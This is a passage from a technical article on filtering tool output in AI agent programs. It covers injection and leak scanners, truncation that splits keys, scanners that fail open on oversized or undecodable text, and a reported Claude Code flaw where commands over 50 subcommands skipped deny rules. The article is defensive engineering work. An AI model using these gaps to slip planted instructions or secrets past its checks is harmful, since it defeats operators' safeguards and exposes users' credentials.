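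The wrapper can also contain outside text. Zeph wraps content after injection scanning and writes the source's identifier, which can be a tool name or a web address, into the opening marker. It escapes quotation marks and angle brackets so that the identifier can't end the marker early. But the function doesn't scan the identifier for instructions or secrets, and web addresses sometimes contain access tokens. The safest repair is to check the identifier separately before wrapping, because a scan of the finished wrapper would include the program's own warnings.

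### The order in published programs

| Program | Order of steps | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| ZeptoClaw 0.7.6 | Cut, validation, leak detection, policy check, injection scanning | Model's context |
| Zeph 0.20.2 | Cut, removal of control characters, injection scanning, escaping, wrapper | Model's context |
| Vallum 0.8.11 | Removal of colour codes, cut, injection scanning, leak detection, wrapper | Model's context |
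| ZeroClaw Labs | Leak detection by the caller, cut | Log |

Truncating before scanning matters less for Zeph than the dummy key suggests, because the `sanitize` function in this version scans for injections, not secrets. A fragment of a key makes the rest easier to guess, while a truncated instruction often has no clear effect. However, the scanner misses an instruction that still works if the essential words come before the cut and the pattern also requires a word after it.

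The documentation for Zeph requires all content from outside sources to pass through `sanitize`, but the function does not scan all of it. It returns the text unchanged, whatever its length, if the operator has switched the sanitiser off or the caller has marked the source as trusted. It also skips injection scanning for recalled conversations and model-written summaries, to avoid false alarms about the user's own words. A summary of a web page can repeat an instruction from that page, so whether it is safe to skip the scan depends on what was summarised. In all these cases the list of injection flags is empty, as it is after a scan that finds nothing.

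Vallum also has a branch for size, but it skips different steps. Output below a set length bypasses summarising and truncation, then rejoins the main path before the security steps. According to Vallum's documentation, its scrubber, which removes secrets and planted instructions, found every secret of a known format in a fixed test collection. That test measured the scrubber alone. In the full pipeline the scrubber runs after truncation, so the result doesn't measure how often truncation splits a secret first.

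ZeroClaw Labs' logging module scans text for leaks before truncating it, so the detector sees whole keys, but this order depends on callers following a convention. The module's documented output includes the text's original size and whether the module truncated it, which a dashboard uses to show a "truncated" badge. The output has no field for whether the leak detector ran.

### Cuts inside a character

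The panic in ZeptoClaw's length branch comes from how Rust handles text. UTF-8 stores an English letter in one byte, `ö` in two, most Chinese and Japanese characters in three and an emoji in four or more. Rust guarantees that its strings are valid UTF-8, so it checks both ends of every slice and panics if either falls inside a character. Rust's *Trait implementations for `str`* uses a text that begins with "Löwe" as an example. The `ö` occupies bytes 1 and 2, so a slice that starts at byte 2 panics.

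Zeph's limit of 65,536 bytes is not a multiple of three either, so it falls inside a character when a text consists of three-byte characters. But Zeph avoids the panic by using a Rust function that moves the cut back to the nearest character boundary, here byte 65,535. This removes at most three extra bytes.

Developers often have to repair this error in several places. The commit *Fix UTF-8 slicing panics*, from a different project, corrects slices in debug logging, API error messages, response logging and the agent display. ZeroClaw's first fix was to the function that executes a tool. A later commit replaced the same kind of slice in the agent's memory consolidation code, which cut at bytes 4,000 and 200, and in `redact`, which shortens secrets for the log.

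The new version of `redact` no longer panics, but it can reveal a short secret in full. It returns only asterisks if the value has at most four bytes. Otherwise it shows the first four characters, or the whole value if it has four or fewer, followed by three asterisks. A Chinese password of two characters has six bytes, so the log would contain the whole password followed by the asterisks. The old code would have panicked on it and logged nothing.

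The commit's new test uses eight Chinese characters and passes. Few real secrets are short enough to trigger the fault, and the repair is a small one. `redact` should count characters in both places, as ZeptoClaw's masking function does. That function returns only asterisks for anything up to eight characters.

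## When a check cannot inspect everything

A pipeline can call all its checks in the right order and still deliver text that none of them has inspected. A scanner may skip a file over its size limit, read only the beginning, crash, or time out. The program must then deliver or withhold the tool output without a complete scan result.

### Four outcomes that are not "clean"

The outcome is *skipped* when the check never starts on the text, usually because a size limit or a setting rules it out. It is *partly inspected* when the check reads only some of the text. It is *failed with an error* when the check starts but breaks before it has a result. It is *timed out* when the program stops waiting for a result, though the check may still finish later.

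All four belong under the verdict "not completed". Many checks can't report that verdict, because they answer only yes or no. This invented function sends text to a scanning service and returns `True` if the service found a problem:

```
1  def has_problem(text):
2      if size(text) > 4_000_000:
3          return False
4      try:
5          findings = scan(first_tokens(text, 512), wait=2)
6      except (ServiceError, Timeout):
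7          return False
8      return len(findings) > 0
```

`first_tokens` keeps the first 512 tokens, each roughly four characters of English, and `wait` is the timeout in seconds.

| What happened | Line that returns | Result | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner read a short text and found nothing | 8 | `False` | Clean |
| The file was 5 MB, so the function never sent it | 3 | `False` | Not completed (skipped) |
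| The text had 2,000 tokens, and the scanner found nothing in the first 512 | 8 | `False` | Not completed (partly inspected) |
| The service returned an error | 7 | `False` | Not completed (error) |
| No answer came within two seconds | 7 | `False` | Not completed (timed out) |

The calling code delivers the text in all five cases. The programmer who wrote line 7 may only have wanted to stop a network fault from crashing the agent, and `False` is the value that lets everything else continue running.

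A function named `is_clean` that returned `False` in the same places would withhold the text instead. This is safer, but it still discards the reason, which the caller needs to decide what to do next. Retrying may work after a timeout, but a 5 MB file will be too large every time. The check should therefore return the reason along with the verdict.

When a scanner reads only the first 512 tokens, a match is enough to block the text, since nothing later can cancel it, but the absence of a match is no evidence about the tokens after them. The program can often make the inspection complete by delivering only the part that the scanner read, as the repaired `prepare` function does by cutting the text first.

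### What Azure OpenAI and Model Armor report

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, violence and other harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, a request completed unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow. The response had HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and the only sign of the failure was an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

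A program could easily overlook that object. A blocked prompt returned status 400, and a blocked answer set `finish_reason` to `content_filter`, but a program that handled both correctly would still treat an unfiltered answer as a clean one. In the documented example, the error also appeared in a field called `content_filter_result`, while the usual findings for an answer appeared in `content_filter_results`, with a final "s". If those spellings are exact, code that read only the usual field would miss the error.

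The service offered an optional scan for instructions planted in documents, but Microsoft applied it only to text that the developer had placed between document tags. A tool result without tags would reach the model without that scan. As documented, the service failed open by default on errors and timeouts but left an error object, so a developer who preferred to fail closed could check for that object and discard the answer. Both behaviours are two years old and may have changed.

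Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, has a separate result for incomplete checks. Google Cloud listed these limits in November 2026:

| What Model Armor looks for | Limit |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions and jailbreaks | 65,536 tokens |
| Harmful content, including child sexual abuse material | 65,536 tokens |
| Sensitive data, such as secrets | 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English |
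| Malicious links | The first 256 links |
| Anything in a file or image | 4 MB, above which it does not scan the file |

A filter that finds a match returns `MATCH_FOUND`, whatever the length of the text. If it finds none, it returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND` for text within the token limit and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` for longer text. This handles partial inspection correctly, but the name `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` is slightly misleading, because a filter must read some of an overlong text to find a match in it.

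A caller that tests only for `MATCH_FOUND` treats the other two results as clean, including `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, so it can deliver text that a filter has flagged. Operators can write exclusion rules, which exempt certain text from a filter, but Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB. If a filter finds a match in a longer text and no rule exempts it in that portion, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` because Model Armor couldn't apply the rules to the whole text.

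Links are a possible gap because the token limits don't apply to them and Google Cloud describes no special result for a text with more than 256 links. A malicious link in 257th place would apparently return `NO_MATCH_FOUND`.

Google Cloud's reference for one of its client libraries lists server errors and permission problems as other possible causes of `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`. A retry may work after a server error, but it won't help if the text is too long, and a permission problem requires a change to the settings. When the text is too long, Model Armor includes a message giving the reason, so the caller should read the message before deciding how to respond.

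These results and limits have changed quickly. In June 2025, according to Google Cloud, text over the limit made detection less accurate but produced no error. By August 2026, Google Cloud documented an `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` result and a limit of 10,000 tokens for detecting planted instructions, less than a sixth of the November figure. A developer who copies such a limit into a program has to keep it up to date, so the program should also check the filter's result.

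LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, can call Model Armor on the way. By default, LiteLLM blocks any attachment that it recognises as a document but cannot submit for scanning. If an operator sets `fail_on_error: false`, LiteLLM instead passes along, unscanned, documents over 4 MB, links to files stored elsewhere and data that fails to decode. If Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment, LiteLLM skips that attachment and scans the others.

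An operator would most likely choose that setting to keep working through a Model Armor outage. But it also admits every oversized or undecodable document even when Model Armor is working, and whoever sends a document controls its size and encoding. Separate settings for outages and unscannable documents would avoid this.

### A small window in front of a large one

Model Armor's limits are high compared with those of small classifiers. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for planted instructions and jailbreaks, has an effective window of 512 tokens. The model behind the filter can read far more. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a context window of 1 million tokens (Anthropic, 2026), about 1,950 times as large.

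A tool output can fit in the model's context and still be too long for the classifier. At four characters per token, the 100,000-byte limit in `prepare` allows about 25,000 tokens. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens covers about 2% of an output that long.

The program can instead split the text into 49 windows, or more if they overlap, and run the classifier on each. This covers the whole text but makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless window in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 49 windows is 1 − 0.999^49, or about 4.8%. For a text that filled the whole million-token context, it would be 86%. An operator can compensate by raising the classifier's threshold for an alarm, but it will then miss more real instructions. Zhou and colleagues argue that even with full coverage, the model can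 combine passages that the classifier only judges separately.

Pattern-based leak detection has no such window, so it may scan a whole output when injection scanning covers only a fraction of it. Each check needs its own verdict, because a single verdict for the whole pipeline would hide this difference.

### Claude Code's limit of 50 subcommands

In spring 2026 the security firm Adversa AI reported a related fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The faulty check inspects commands before the agent runs them, not the output of tools, but it also had a size limit and an unsafe fallback.

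Anthropic documents three kinds of rules that users of Claude Code can write to control what the agent may do. Deny rules prevent an action, ask rules require confirmation, and allow rules let an action proceed without approval. Claude Code evaluates them in that order, so a deny rule should override the others. A shell command can chain many smaller commands, so Claude Code splits it and checks each part.

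According to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, analysing every part of a complex command had frozen the interface, so Anthropic limited the analysis to 50 subcommands. If a command had more, Claude Code skipped the analysis, including the deny rules, and asked the user for permission. A comment in the code described asking as a "safe default". SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, which summarises coverage by The Register, gives the same limit and fallback but also relies on Adversa AI's findings.

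Asking the user for approval is a reasonable fallback for a command that no rule mentions, but it turned an outright ban on a program into one the user could override by clicking yes. The prompt included a notice that the command had too many parts to check individually, so the claim in Adversa AI's title that Claude Code "silently bypassed" the rules goes too far. But the prompt did not indicate that a deny rule might apply. The title also attributes the problem to the number of tokens that checks use, although the report describes a frozen interface and says that matching against deny rules takes little computation. The firm sells security testing, which is a reason to separate its findings from its wider claims about the industry.

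Adversa AI prefers to compare every subcommand with the deny rules first and apply the limit only to the slower analysis. A newer parser in the same code already checked deny rules before falling back, but public builds didn't use it. Changing the fallback from "ask" to "deny" would take one line, but it would block every harmless command with more than 50 subcommands. The preferred repair also suits output filters: if a classifier is too slow for long text, the limit should apply only to the classifier, and the faster pattern search should still run on everything.

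It is unclear when Anthropic repaired the fault. In an update dated 4 April, Adversa AI wrote that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly fixed" it, and cited the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". That phrase appears in NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, in an entry about PowerShell, a Windows command shell, but the reported fault was in the code for Bash, a different shell. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention the limit of 50 in its entries for versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.114, but it lists two similar repairs. Version 2.1.98 fixed a fault that turned Bash deny rules into prompts for certain piped commands, and version 2.1.101 stopped a hook, a check that users attach to the agent's actions, from downgrading a deny rule to a prompt.

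Claude Code 2.1.214, released in July 2026, also limits command length. *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that this version always prompts the user before running a command over 10,000 characters. This is stricter than letting an allow rule approve the command. Whether deny rules still apply depends on whether Claude Code checks them before the length.

The same release fixed a bug in how Claude Code handled hooks. A hook can block an action by ending with exit code 2, but before the fix, Claude Code did not block the action if the hook's accompanying data was malformed. In November, Anthropic added an `onFailure: "block"` option for hooks in its developer kit, which blocks the action when a hook fails. Developers have to select this option, which suggests that hooks still fail open by default.

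### The case for failing open

The argument for delivering text after a failed check has four premises:

1. Checks often fail for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a network fault.
2. Most tool output is harmless, so withholding it mostly loses harmless results.
3. An agent may need hundreds of results to finish a task, and losing one can stop it.
4. Other protections remain, such as the model's training and the approval of risky actions.

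To quantify the third premise, suppose a scanning service answers 99.9% of calls and its failures are independent. In a task with 200 calls, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.999^200, or about 82%. The other 18% of tasks meet at least one failure, and the operator would lose all of them if every failure ended the task.

One retry prevents most of these failures. If the two attempts fail independently, both fail once in a million calls, which reduces the chance of a failure in a 200-call task to about 0.02%. But if half of all failures last through the retry, about 0.05% of calls still fail, and 9.5% of tasks are affected.

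Real failures tend to come in outages, so the 18% is a poor estimate for a service that fails rarely but for a long time. An availability of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If those minutes are consecutive, a task that takes 20 minutes has only about a 0.15% chance of overlapping them. An immediate retry will help few of the tasks that do overlap, so most have to wait or continue without the result.

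The fourth premise is stronger for planted instructions than for secrets. A model may ignore a planted instruction, and an approval step may stop the resulting action, but neither removes a secret such as a key from the context once the program has put it there.

Adversa AI claims that operations teams quickly learn to bypass prompts that block automated workflows. The report gives no figures, but the concern is plausible. A team that switches off its filter loses more protection than one whose filter fails open on one call in 1,000.

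### The case for failing closed

The main argument for failing closed is that the first premise is false. Whoever writes a web page controls its length, encoding and number of links. If any of these can stop a check from finishing, and the program delivers content even when its check did not finish, the writer can disable the check.

If a scanner that catches 90% of planted instructions is unavailable at random for 0.1% of calls and fails open, it still catches 89.91%. If it instead lets through every text over a certain length unscanned, it catches none of the instructions in texts that their authors have made long enough. This weakness won't show up in the service's availability record, because the service was up the whole time.

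The other main premise is that wrongly delivering a result does more harm than wrongly withholding it. The agent can usually fetch a withheld result again, but somebody has to replace a leaked key, and nobody can recall an email that the agent has sent. The premise is true of most tool output, but an agent that relays alarms from a hospital ward may do more harm by losing a message than by delivering one unscanned.

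Failing closed also lets an outsider interrupt the agent. Anyone who can add an enormous comment to a support ticket can stop the agent from reading that ticket. This is less dangerous than letting an outsider instruct the agent, and the user is more likely to notice it.

The dispute is mostly about different kinds of failure, so using one default for all of them is a mistake. The right default depends on whether the text's author can cause the failure, whether a retry could succeed, and what the sink could do with the text.

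| Cause | Can the text's author trigger it? | Does a retry help? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text over a size limit | Yes | No | Deliver only the inspected part, or withhold |
| Data that does not decode | Yes | No | Withhold |
| Timeout | Sometimes | Sometimes | Retry once, then withhold |
| Exhausted quota | Sometimes | After a wait | Wait and retry, then withhold |
| Service outage | Rarely | After a wait | Retry, then decide by sink |

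During an outage, an operator might let unscanned text reach an agent that can only summarise public web pages for one user, but such text should not reach an agent that can read private files and send email.

### Withholding, retrying, quarantine and review

If the program withholds a result, it should send the model a notice that the tool ran but a check did not finish, and give the reason so that the model can adapt. If a log is too long to scan, for example, the model can request the last 200 lines or search for a particular error, and every check can then run on the smaller result. The notice must be fixed text and must not include the scanner's own error message.

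A refusal also doesn't have to end the task. In November 2026 Anthropic added a Claude Code setting for denying any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and letting the agent continue. This suits unattended runs, and an agent whose request is denied can often find another way to finish.

Retries need a limit and a growing delay. According to Anthropic, Claude Code before version 2.1.98 could use up all its attempts in about 13 seconds when the server specified only a short wait. Anthropic then made a growing delay the minimum wait. Claude Code was retrying requests to the model, but retrying requests to a scanning service can cause the same problem. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 queries per minute for a project. If many agents together exceed it and all retry at once, they are likely to exceed it again.

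Quarantine is useful when the task can wait. The program stores the raw output where the agent's tools cannot read it, reports to the model that the result is pending, and rescans the output when the service recovers. A background job can also spend minutes scanning a large file that could not be scanned within a two-second limit. The stored copy may contain secrets, so the store is also a sink and needs access controls and a deletion date.

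A looser alternative is to deliver the unscanned text but disable every tool that can send data out or change anything. This limits what a planted instruction can do, but it helps much less against a leak, because the key is already in the context and perhaps in a log. If the scanner later returns "blocked", the program can remove the text from the context before its next request to the model, but it cannot undo what the model did in the meantime.

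Human review is expensive, and its cost depends largely on retries. An operator that runs 1,000 tasks a day, with 200 calls per task, makes 200,000 calls a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, reviewers would receive 200 results a day, and one independent retry would reduce that to one every five days.

Long outputs are a problem for human reviewers too. An output of 100,000 characters is about 17,000 words of English, which takes more than an hour to read, and most people would approve it after a glance. Reviewers would also see any secret it contained, so the operator has to choose people who are allowed to see such material. According to Anthropic, since October 2026 Claude Code has not let users approve an action from its list of recently blocked actions unless they can read the whole action, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window too short to show it.

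## Other branches that carry text around the checks

A pipeline that handles long outputs and unfinished scans correctly still checks only the text that enters it. Agent programs have other routes to the model and the user for error messages, output from exempted tools, streamed replies, saved copies and images. Programmers usually add these routes for sensible reasons, but any of them can let text bypass the checks.

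### Error messages

In IronClaw 0.22.0, the function `process_tool_result` turns the outcome of a tool call into the message that the model reads. Translated from Rust and slightly shortened, it works like this:

```
1  def process_tool_result(tool_name, result):
2      if result.ok:
3          checked = sanitize_tool_output(tool_name, result.output)
4          content = wrap_for_llm(tool_name, checked.content)
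5      else:
6          content = "Error: " + str(result.error)
7      return tool_message(tool_name, content)
```

Lines 3 and 4 sanitise and wrap a successful result, but line 6 copies an error into the message without checking it or adding the markers that identify outside text.

Suppose a database tool fails to connect, and the error from its database library includes the address it tried, with the password. The tool returns that error to `execute_tool_with_safety`, the function that ran it. This function converts the error to text and stores it as the reason in a new error, `ExecutionFailed`. `process_tool_result` then puts "Error: " in front, and the model receives the password. One of the published tests confirms that the conversion preserves the original message, by making a tool fail with "intentional failure" and requiring those words in the resulting error.

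Despite its name, `execute_tool_with_safety` checks only the arguments a tool receives, not what the tool returns. It writes raw errors to the debug log, although it masks sensitive arguments there and records only the size of a successful result.

Some errors are harmless, such as a timeout error that contains only the tool's name and the time limit. But the documentation for a fork of IronClaw lists an error type, `ExternalService`, that holds free text. If a tool fills it with a remote server's response, the server's owner can send text through the unchecked branch by answering with an error.

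Programmers treat errors separately partly because the model needs them. If a file name is wrong, the model can correct it only after reading the error message. In Pydantic's library, errors skip the step that shortens long results, so the model always gets the full error.

In many programming languages, a tool reports a serious failure by throwing an exception, which skips the remaining lines of the function, including any call to a filter. The *ToolResult* documentation for Open Agent Loops, an agent library, describes a loop that catches the exception and gives the model its message as tool output. But a shell command that ends with a failure code can come back as a normal result. If a program filters only normal results, whether an error message is filtered depends on how the tool's author chose to report the failure.

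The Elixir library LangChain sends the model an exception's message and its location in the source code, so its documentation advises tool authors to keep secrets out of exception messages. This works for messages they write themselves, but many others come from libraries and remote servers.

NEAR AI, which develops IronClaw, has since changed the error branch. Its release notes of 31 March, *ironclaw-v0.24.0* (2026), include the entry "sanitize tool error results before llm injection". The entry doesn't specify which checks now run.

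Hermes Agent, another agent program, ported the change. According to its test file, *test sanitize tool error*, the port removes tags that imitate the structure of a conversation but keeps the words between them. It also strips code-block markers, caps the message's length and adds a fixed label at the front. None of the tests contains a secret, so they would all pass even if the port let a password through. NEAR AI's original may do more, but an error that is sanitized only in these ways has still bypassed leak detection.

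Hermes Agent also has an error message that skips this function. If the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the program returns "Unknown tool", apparently followed by the requested name. The reason given in a test comment is that a fixed sentence has nothing to clean. Skipping the function is reasonable for the model's context, because the model has just written the name itself, but the name might not have appeared in a log or on a user's screen before.

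The 0.22.0 code is old, since NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026) dates from 27 August. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0-rc.1* lists several earlier commands that have no equivalent in the new version, so some fixes from the 0.x series may not have carried over either. OSV's *nearai ironclaw shell.rs classify_command_risk command injection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-18980, which affects IronClaw up to 0.29.1, as a command-injection fault in a function that, as its name indicates, classifies the risk of commands. The vulnerability therefore isn't evidence about how the program filters tool output.

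To close the error branch, the program can use it only to choose the text and then send both kinds of text through the same steps:

```
1  def process_tool_result(tool_name, result):
2      if result.ok:
3          text = result.output
4      else:
5          text = "Error: " + str(result.error)
6      checked = sanitize_tool_output(tool_name, text)
7      content = wrap_for_llm(tool_name, checked.content)
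8      return tool_message(tool_name, content)
```

The model still receives harmless errors in full. The debug log needs separate masking because the program writes to it before this function runs.

Error messages also reach users. NEAR AI's *ironclaw v0.15.0* (2026) added error details for failed tool calls to IronClaw's web interface. By contrast, OpenClaw now shows only a summary of a tool failure by default, according to its *docs*, and users have to turn on a verbose mode to see details such as provider messages and fragments of local file paths. This default reduces accidental leaks, but the details still need a leak scan when verbose mode is on.

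### Exempted tools and switched-off checks

In IronClaw 0.22.0, every successful result on this path goes to the filter, even if the tool defines its `requires_sanitization` method to return `false`. The method's name suggests that a tool can use it to exempt its own output, and all four test tools in the published file return `false`. But neither `execute_tool_with_safety` nor `process_tool_result` calls the method, and `process_tool_result` can't, because it receives only the tool's name.

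An unused exemption can still cause trouble later. If a developer made this path check the method's return value to save time, every tool that returns `false` would lose its checks at once. Some tool authors may have chosen `false` when it had no effect.

Even a simple tool can return text that someone else wrote. An echo tool repeats its arguments, which the model may have copied from a web page, and a memory tool returns whatever an earlier task saved. Developers usually exempt a tool because its output seems too simple to need scanning, which is easy to misjudge. Exempting a type of data is safer than exempting a tool. For example, a calculator's result needs no injection scan if the program accepts only a number from it.

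ZeptoClaw's master switch, `enabled`, is a broader exemption that is handled in the calling code rather than in `scan`. In ZeptoClaw 0.7.1, that code includes `execute_tool`, a shared function that handles calls from the agent's own model and from outside programs that connect through MCP. Sharing the function gives developers fewer places to keep consistent. However, approval prompts and hooks remain in the agent's main loop, so calls from outside programs don't pass through them. If a developer put an output check in that loop, every outside program would bypass it.

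The settings can also be misleading. A test in ZeptoClaw 0.8.2 loads a configuration that turns the master switch off but doesn't mention injection scanning, which stays on by default. If the caller followed the master switch and never ran `scan`, a status page that displayed only the injection setting would still show "on".

The per-scan exemptions in 0.8.2 are much narrower. The caller lists the policy rules to ignore by name, in plain text, so a misspelled name should match no rule and leave all of them active. The published test uses the exemption on a tool's input, where shell code is normal, but `scan` doesn't distinguish input from output, so a caller could use it on output as well.

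The result also has no field for ignored rules, so someone reading it later can't tell whether the text broke no rule or broke one that the caller had suppressed. Adding the names of the ignored rules to the result would fix this. The function could also reject exemptions for output unless the operator has allowed them.

### One guard for several exits

An agent's reply can reach the user through a chat service, a web gateway, a WebSocket (a connection that stays open in both directions), or an endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface so that existing programs can use the agent. Programmers add these routes to support different clients, often at different times, so a check on one doesn't automatically protect the others.

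The *Enject-Inspired Hardening Notes* (2026) for the agent program ZeroClaw explain that an operator's strict leak controls for chat channels could be "silently downgraded" at the gateway and the WebSocket, which used hard-coded defaults. In February 2026 the developers put all four output paths under one policy, the outbound leak guard. By default it is on and masks any credentials it finds. Operators can have it block the output instead, in which case the user receives a fixed message.

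The guard can't replace the filter on tool output, because it runs only after a missed key has entered the model's context.

In ZeroClaw's *security* commit, the function for chat channels first strips leftover tool-call markup from the reply, then runs the leak detector if the guard is on. If the guard is off, it returns the text under the label `Sanitized`, which is also the label for text that has passed the detector. The label is accurate about the markup, but a caller can't tell from it whether a leak scan ran. A separate label for unscanned text would solve this.

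The code handles missing settings better. If no configuration for the guard is loaded, the program uses the defaults, which keep the guard on. An operator who had chosen "block" would then get masking, which is weaker than intended, but the guard wouldn't fail open.

When the guard blocks a reply, the program logs a short preview of it. The program masks credentials in the reply before shortening it, so shortening it can't leave a readable part of any key that the detector has found. It then removes credentials from the preview a second time.

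The exits share a policy but apparently apply it through separate functions. The ZeroClaw notes list tests of the "block" setting for chat channels, the gateway and the WebSocket, and the test names refer to a different function for each. The list has no such test for the OpenAI-compatible endpoint. The notes recommend checking that any future exit follows the same policy. Developers will have to remember to do this unless all replies pass through a single function.

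IronClaw faced a similar problem when it gained a second engine for running tasks. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.25.0* (2026) announces the engine and lists a separate fix that sanitises login addresses on the new engine's path. The risk is common when a program runs old and new versions of a component side by side.

An OpenClaw fix shows how to close such a gap, although the fault concerned formatting rather than safety. Mistral's models accept only tool-call identifiers of exactly nine alphanumeric characters. OpenClaw corrected the identifiers in old messages when an attempt started, but new tool calls during the attempt took a path that skipped this step. The developers moved the correction into a wrapper around the function that sends requests to the model, so it now applies to every request.

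### Why streaming needs a buffer

Many programs stream a reply, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it, so users don't have to wait for the whole reply. This makes leaks harder to detect. The 51-character dummy key that begins with `sk-` would arrive in 13 pieces if each piece had about four characters. No single piece matches the detector's pattern, and by the time the last one completes the key, the user already has the other 12.

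When the guard is on, ZeroClaw buffers each streamed reply on the OpenAI-compatible endpoint and scans the full text before sending any of it. Users lose most of the benefit of streaming. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply would take 20 seconds to appear.

A smaller buffer is enough if, for example, every secret that the detector recognises has exactly 51 characters. After each new piece, the program masks any complete match and sends everything except the last 50 characters. An unfinished secret has at most 50 characters, so all of it is still in the buffer. When the reply ends, the program scans and sends the rest. At the same speed, holding back 50 characters delays the text by only about a quarter of a second.

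This method fails for patterns without a maximum length, unless the scanner carries partial matches forward. It also can't enforce the "block" setting, because the program can't retract the start of a reply after finding a secret near the end. An operator who wants to withhold the entire reply has to accept the full delay.

The notes list three remaining gaps. An attacker may still get the model to print secrets from tool output. Other processes on the computer with equivalent privileges can read secrets in a child process's environment. Some tools other than `file_read` may accept sensitive material without the same policy checks.

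The last gap is another parallel route. By default, `file_read` refuses files likely to contain secrets, such as `.env` files and private keys. It checks both the path the model supplied and the real path after following symbolic links. It also refuses any file with a second hard link, because a harmless-looking name could then refer to a sensitive file elsewhere. These checks cover only the file tools, so if the agent can also run a shell command that prints files, that command needs equivalent checks.

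### Saved copies of long results

To keep the context small, many agents shorten a large result for the model but save the full version. Pydantic's library does this by default for results of 10,000 characters or more. It writes the whole result to a file and gives the model a preview with a reference to the file. The model can then use a tool called `read_tool_result` to read a range of lines or search for a phrase.

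Each later read of the file gives the model text it hasn't received before. Suppose a log has 200,000 characters, with a storage key near character 150,000. A filter that checks only the preview correctly finds no secret there. The model later searches the file for "storage" and receives the line with the key. If the program treats the verdict on the preview as valid for the whole file, this read bypasses the filter.

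The program could scan the full text before saving it or scan whatever each read returns, and the two scans catch different secrets. The table applies to a program whose detector recognises a private key only by its header line, as ZeptoClaw's does, and which masks or withholds whatever the detector finds.

| Secret in the saved file | Scan before saving | Scan at each read |
|---|---|---|
| Access key on a single line | Found | Found |
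| Private key, when the model reads only the lines below the header | Found | Missed |
| Access key in a format that the operator added to the detector later | Missed | Found |

Doing both is therefore safest. Files that are kept after the task ends also need a scan at each read. Pydantic's default store keeps files indefinitely so that later runs and other agents can read them, and a later agent may have a stricter policy than the agent that made the file. Operators can set the store to delete old files automatically, and the documentation's example uses a six-hour limit.

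The store's access controls restrict which files the model can read, but they don't restrict what those files contain. Only the owner of the directory can open it, and `read_tool_result` rejects references that lead outside it.

The library exempts `read_tool_result` from its size limits. Without that exemption, the program could save a long excerpt to another file and give the model another preview. But if a developer added leak detection to the step that enforces the limits and put it behind the same exemption, saved results would reach the model unscanned.

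Pydantic also lets programs chain ways of shortening a result, such as asking a model for a summary, saving the full text if that fails, and cutting the text if saving fails too. The full text may therefore go to a file or to a summarising model, which can be different from the agent's own. For programs that must resume after a crash, the library also writes the text for a built-in summary to a journal. The model, file and journal are all sinks, so leak detection should run before the program chooses how to shorten the result.

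Old results can also return through the conversation history. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* removes the `toolResult.details` field from the transcripts given to the model and from the input to compaction, the step that condenses an old conversation to save space. The stated aim is to reduce the risk that planted instructions take effect when they are read again. Recordings can expose secrets in a similar way, and IronClaw's *Release Notes* for 0.26.0 include a fix that masks web credentials in them.

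### Structured data, images and files

Most output filters take a string, but tools also return other kinds of data. A programmer who wants to avoid a crash may write something like this:

```
1  def check_result(result):
2      if not is_text(result):
3          return result
4      return wrap(sanitize(result))
```

Line 3 is another early return, which lets through any type of result that the filter doesn't handle. The program should instead handle each permitted type explicitly and withhold the rest. A new type of result will then fail visibly until somebody writes a check for it.

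Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool result can contain text, images, audio and embedded files, plus a separate field for structured data. The protocol also recommends that a server repeat the structured data as text for older clients. A filter that masks a key in the text may therefore leave the same key unmasked in the structured field. The program has to check both copies or discard one.

Zscaler's tool server has a function that sanitises the strings inside nested lists and dictionaries. It has a depth limit, which protects the program from extremely nested data. Such a limit is safe only if the program removes or withholds anything below it. If the function returned the deeper values unchanged, it would have the same fault as the size branch in `prepare`.

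Checking each string separately can also miss a secret. An ordinary password has no recognisable format, so a detector may identify it only by a nearby label such as "password". In structured data, the label is often the field's name and the password is its value, so scanning the value alone finds nothing. The program can avoid this by scanning each field's name and value together. Field names also need checking because an outside service may have written them too.

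Size limits also treat non-text data differently. A tool in Pydantic's library can return a main value and additional content for the model. If the additional content is too large and isn't text, the library issues a warning and passes it on at full size, because it can't safely truncate an image. This is sensible for a size limit, but a security filter that did the same would fail open.

Ordinary text can contain non-text data, such as an image embedded in a web page as base64, a long string of letters and digits that is meaningless to a pattern scanner. ZeptoClaw 0.9.2 removes these embedded images and long runs of hexadecimal digits before the result goes to the model. The model loses the image, but the pipeline no longer delivers this data uninspected.

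Agents that work with screenshots can't discard images. If a screenshot of a settings page shows an access key, the model may be able to read it even though a text scanner can't. The program can extract the text with character recognition, scan it, and cover the matching area of the image. A pattern for 48 letters and digits still matches if the software mistakes one letter for another, but not if it inserts a space or the key wraps onto a second line. If the program doesn't extract the text, it should record leak detection as "not completed" for the image and apply the operator's rule for unfinished checks.

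## Designing a pipeline in which every path passes every check

Structuring the program so that text can reach a sink only through the checks is more reliable than repairing error messages, saved files and streamed replies one by one, because every new route would need its own repair. With this structure, a reviewer can verify complete mediation in a few places in the code, and contributors do not have to remember to add the checks themselves.

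### Dominance

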